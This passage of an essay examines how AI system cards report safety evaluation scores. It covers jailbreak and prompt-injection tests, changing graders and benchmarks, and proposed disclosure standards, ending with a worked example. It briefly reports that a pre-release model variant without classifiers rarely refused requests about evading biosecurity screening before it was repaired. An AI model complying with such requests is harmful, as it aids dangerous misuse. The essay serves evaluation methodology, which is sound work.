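Anthropic's cards are more informative about system prompts. The Fable 5.1 card reports that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, in both single messages and longer conversations. The earlier Fable 5 card reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with these, and with some weaknesses in child safety, by updating the claude.ai prompt, and planned to address them in training for later releases. Companies that build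 their own products on the API don't get Anthropic's prompt, so the regressions remained for them.

### OpenAI's warning about older scores

The GPT-6 Astra card includes results on the Production Benchmarks, which consist of conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare these results with scores that appear only in earlier cards, because its policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change over time.

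Some of these changes alter the quantity being estimated, and others only improve how it is measured. The warning covers both kinds but doesn't specify which changes applied to a particular score, so readers learn that an old comparison is unreliable but not how to fix it.

OpenAI notes that the new table's scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the values it published at launch. Suppose an old card gave a model 90% and a new card gives it 86%. If the model's weights had stayed the same, the four-point drop would measure the effect of the new setup, apart from noise. But if the 86% belongs to a later version of the model, the drop combines the effects of the new setup and the changed weights.

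The two-point gap between 86 and 84 is more useful to a customer choosing between the two current models, because both were scored on the current test. To use the older score as well, the reader would need to know which dated version of the test was used for each score.

### Test items that older models failed

Even when both models run on the same items in the same setup, the way the developer chose the items can make the comparison unfair. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. It also built a fixed set of jailbreaks from attacks that other models had written to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expects lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

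A test built from an old model's failures can make a new model look safer when it is not. Suppose each model gives unsafe answers to 100 of the same 1,000 requests, and 50 of those failures are shared. If an evaluator builds a test from the old model's 100 failures, the old model will score 0% and the new model 50%, even though they are equally safe on the original 1,000 requests. If answers vary between runs, the old model will do somewhat better when retested, but the comparison will still favour the new one.

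OpenAI took half of its fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. This is a good check on whether Astra only learned to resist one attacker's style. It doesn't remove the advantage described here, because the attackers targeted older models.

OpenAI's multi-turn test is better evidence of an improvement because the attacker adapts to the model being tested after each answer, rather than using an attack fixed in advance against an older model. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. The attackers were new to Astra and, according to OpenAI, quite different from those in its training. Developers could make the fixed test easier to interpret by stating in the card which models' failures the items came from, and by adding a random sample of requests not selected for difficulty.

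### Corrections, new categories and outside tests

Developers sometimes correct a card after publication. On September 22, 19 days after the Astra card came out, OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because of a misconfiguration. The change-log entry does not identify the faulty setting or give the size of the correction. A reader with a saved copy of the first version could work out the size, but not whether the same fault had affected earlier models.

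Another entry from the same day is much more useful for attribution. OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests, and it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix while keeping the original results in the main text. Readers can compare the two sets of scores to estimate how much the new tests changed Astra's results. The shift may be different for other models, but the comparison is more useful than a series that just ends. OpenAI's series for its older "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling" tests of prompt injection ended because recent models had reached the top of the scale.

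Change logs can also reveal confusion about names. Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Claude Mythos Preview one day after publication, removing a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to the new model. It also renamed its internal version of ECI, a capability index, so that readers wouldn't confuse it with the public leaderboard.

According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the same card's appendix, Anthropic changed its standard safety tests by adding a category for illegal and controlled substances, splitting one category in two, and merging two others. The overall harmless response rate was 97.84%, about 1.4 points below that of Opus 4.6. If the Opus figure came from the older categories, the added category could explain the whole difference. For example, if nine of ten equally weighted categories stayed at 99.2%, a new one at 85.6% would lower the average to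 97.84%. This explanation would fail if Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 on the new categories. A developer can show which case applies with one sentence on where the older figure came from.

Some effects of the setup are harder to quantify. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes detailed commentaries on system cards, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic adds that the teams had significant operational problems, which it attributes to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model. If the Opus 5.5 teams had fewer such problems, the increase understates the new model's contribution. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic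 should specify what higher result would have triggered its next safety threshold. Without that information, readers can't tell how much a faulty tool could have affected the decision.

Outside evaluators can test the effects of a model and its safeguards separately if the developer gives them access to versions with different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several such variants, all using the same checkpoint (one saved set of weights). In one variant, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers around the model. Another had no biological safeguards, and others had the full protections of the public product.

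An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers rarely refused a set of requests about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed both the weakness and the repair. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, so the result for "GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers" reversed in less than three weeks, before the public release.

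Any claim about the weights depends on how OpenAI made the repair. Further training would produce a different model in the sense used here, but new instructions would leave the checkpoint unchanged and protect only people who use the model with those instructions.

### What standards bodies and researchers ask for

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results.

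The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced in December 2025 that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. Its ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The announcement commits them to shared and rigorous approaches but does not list the details a report must include. The network's joint exercises are a more practical guide, since they showed that teams could explain differing scores once they exchanged code and logs.

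Two research papers contain more specific requests. Bin Safi proposes eight disclosures for every published jailbreak rate:

1. the grader's exact version and size, the number of times it read each answer, and the voting rule;
2. how often each grader used each label;
3. the full grading instructions, and how far any revision moved the score;
4. the rule for answers that are not refusals but contain nothing harmful;
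5. the temperatures of the model and the grader, and how often the grader disagreed with itself;
6. the source of the harmful requests and the rule for selecting them;
7. the details of any human labelling, or a statement that there was none;
8. both the compliance rate and the non-refusal rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to write down their threat model before choosing a judge and prompts.

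| Subject | Bin Safi | Chouldechova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Full grading instructions and rules for doubtful cases | Success criteria, stated separately from the judge that applies them |
| Requests | Source and selection rule | The wider range of attacks that the requests represent |
| Grader errors | Label counts, self-disagreement and any human labels | The judge's accuracy for each tested model |
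| Settings of the tested model | Temperature | System prompt, temperature, token limit and other settings |
| Attempts | Number of grader calls per answer | The attacker's resources, and how several attempts become one score |
| Final score | Compliance and non-refusal rates | The probability that the score estimates |

Bin Safi's list is easier to check. A reviewer can see whether a paper includes the label counts, but must judge whether 400 requests represent the attacks that matter. However, the list concentrates on grading. None of the eight items covers the tested model's dated version, system prompt, scaffold, tools, filters or token limit, although Bin Safi reports a system prompt and a 700-token limit in the description of the experiment. A developer could therefore weaken a system prompt between two releases and satisfy all eight items both times.

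The approach of Chouldechova and colleagues covers more of the setup and would show when one attempt is being compared with the best of 392. To work out how much of a particular change came from the weights, readers also need the developer to publish at least one result that connects the two tests, such as the old model's score in the new setup.

Bin Safi's own paper meets only seven of the eight items, because Google and Anthropic don't disclose the sizes of two of the graders. The missing sizes matter little for attribution, since size poorly predicted how the graders in that study behaved. A grader's dated version is more useful than its size, because it lets others rerun the same grader.

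### Version numbers for shared test code

Many laboratories run the same public test code, such as Inspect Evals, a collection of tests written for the Inspect framework. One repair to shared code can change the scores of every laboratory that uses it. Two evaluators who report scores from the same test may have run different code if one downloaded it before a repair and the other after.

A commit identifier, the string that version-control software assigns to each saved state of the code, shows exactly which code an evaluator ran, but not whether two states of the code give comparable scores. A version number can show this if the maintainers raise it whenever a change might affect scores and leave it alone when they only correct the documentation. For instance, if a test accepted any capital letter as an answer, a maintainer who fixes that rule might raise the version from 1 to 2 and record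 the fix in the change log, noting that multiple-choice scores may change.

Evaluators need to record the versions of both the test and the framework, because fixes to the framework, like those made to Inspect in October 2026, can change a score even when nobody has edited the test.

Version numbers also can't capture every change outside the code. A provider may assign a judge model's name to new weights, and tasks can drift, as some in Terminal-Bench did, without any version number changing. An evaluator can guard against some of these changes by storing a copy of the data and the software environment with the results.

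Bin Safi goes further and supplies scripts that compare every percentage in the paper with the released labels and rebuild all the tables and figures in under a minute. This can catch errors in copying and calculation, but not wrong labels.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

Most of the items above would cost little. Bin Safi describes the eight disclosures as free, which is nearly true because an evaluator already has the grading instructions and the label counts. Rerunning an old model costs money, but at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of about $1.84 per attempt, 500 more attempts would cost about $920. Some agent tests cost far more, and for those a developer could rerun the old model on a random subset of tasks.

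Retired models are a more serious obstacle for outside evaluators than for developers, who can still run a model internally if they keep its weights. Outside evaluators can avoid the problem by running the old model on the new tasks before it is shut down, as METR did with two models. If nobody can run the model, the evaluator can regrade its stored answers, or at least mark the break in the series.

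The third objection is that published test items end up in training data, which would make the next model's score meaningless. This is a good reason to keep the items private, but not everything about them. A developer can publish how many items it replaced and how it chose the new ones. It can also publish a hash of the test file, a short string computed from the file that would later prove the file hadn't changed. If it published the verdict for each item under an anonymous number, readers could compare two models item by item without seeing the text, and get a much narrower confidence interval for the difference between their scores.

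Security also limits disclosure, because the answers to a biological test may be dangerous, and so may detailed grading instructions that describe a correct answer. Bin Safi released the item numbers, labels, votes and grading instructions, but restricted access to the models' responses. For the most sensitive tests, even the instructions may have to stay private. An outside group with privileged access, as SecureBio had, can then check the details and publish a summary. Readers have to trust that group, but they no longer depend only on the developer's account.

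### A disclosure form for the 90-to-84 example

The necessary information fits in a short form. The example below uses invented details for the model that scored 90% and its successor that scored 84%.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Old: version of March 2, 2026. New: version of September 1, 2026 |
| Published scores | Old: 450 of 500 answers safe (90%). New: 420 of 500 (84%) |
| Unchanged settings | Single call, no tools or filters, temperature 1, limit of 4,000 tokens, one answer per request |
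| System prompt | Rewritten; both texts attached |
| Test items | 120 of 500 replaced, chosen without looking at either model's answers |
| Grader | New dated version; partial help now counts as harmful |
| Test code | Same framework and test versions in both runs |
| Old answers with the new grader | 87% safe |
| Old model in the new setup | 425 of 500 safe (85%) |
| Both models in the new setup | 20 requests answered safely only by the old model, 15 only by the new one |
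| Difference between the models | −1.0 point (95% interval −3.3 to +1.3) |
| Human check | 100 random answers from each model; grader disagreed with people on 4 from the old and 5 from the new |
| Not tested | New model in the old setup |
| Supported claim | The old model also scores lower in the new setup; no clear difference between the models there |

The old model scored five points lower in the new setup, which accounts for most of the six-point fall. Regrading its stored answers explains about three of those points, and the other two could come from the new prompt, the replaced items or noise between runs. In the new setup, the new model scored one point lower than the old one, a difference well within the noise.

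The form doesn't support a claim that the models are equally safe, because the 90% interval for the difference (−2.9 to +0.9) extends beyond an equivalence margin of two points. The developer would need more items, or several answers to each request, to make that claim.
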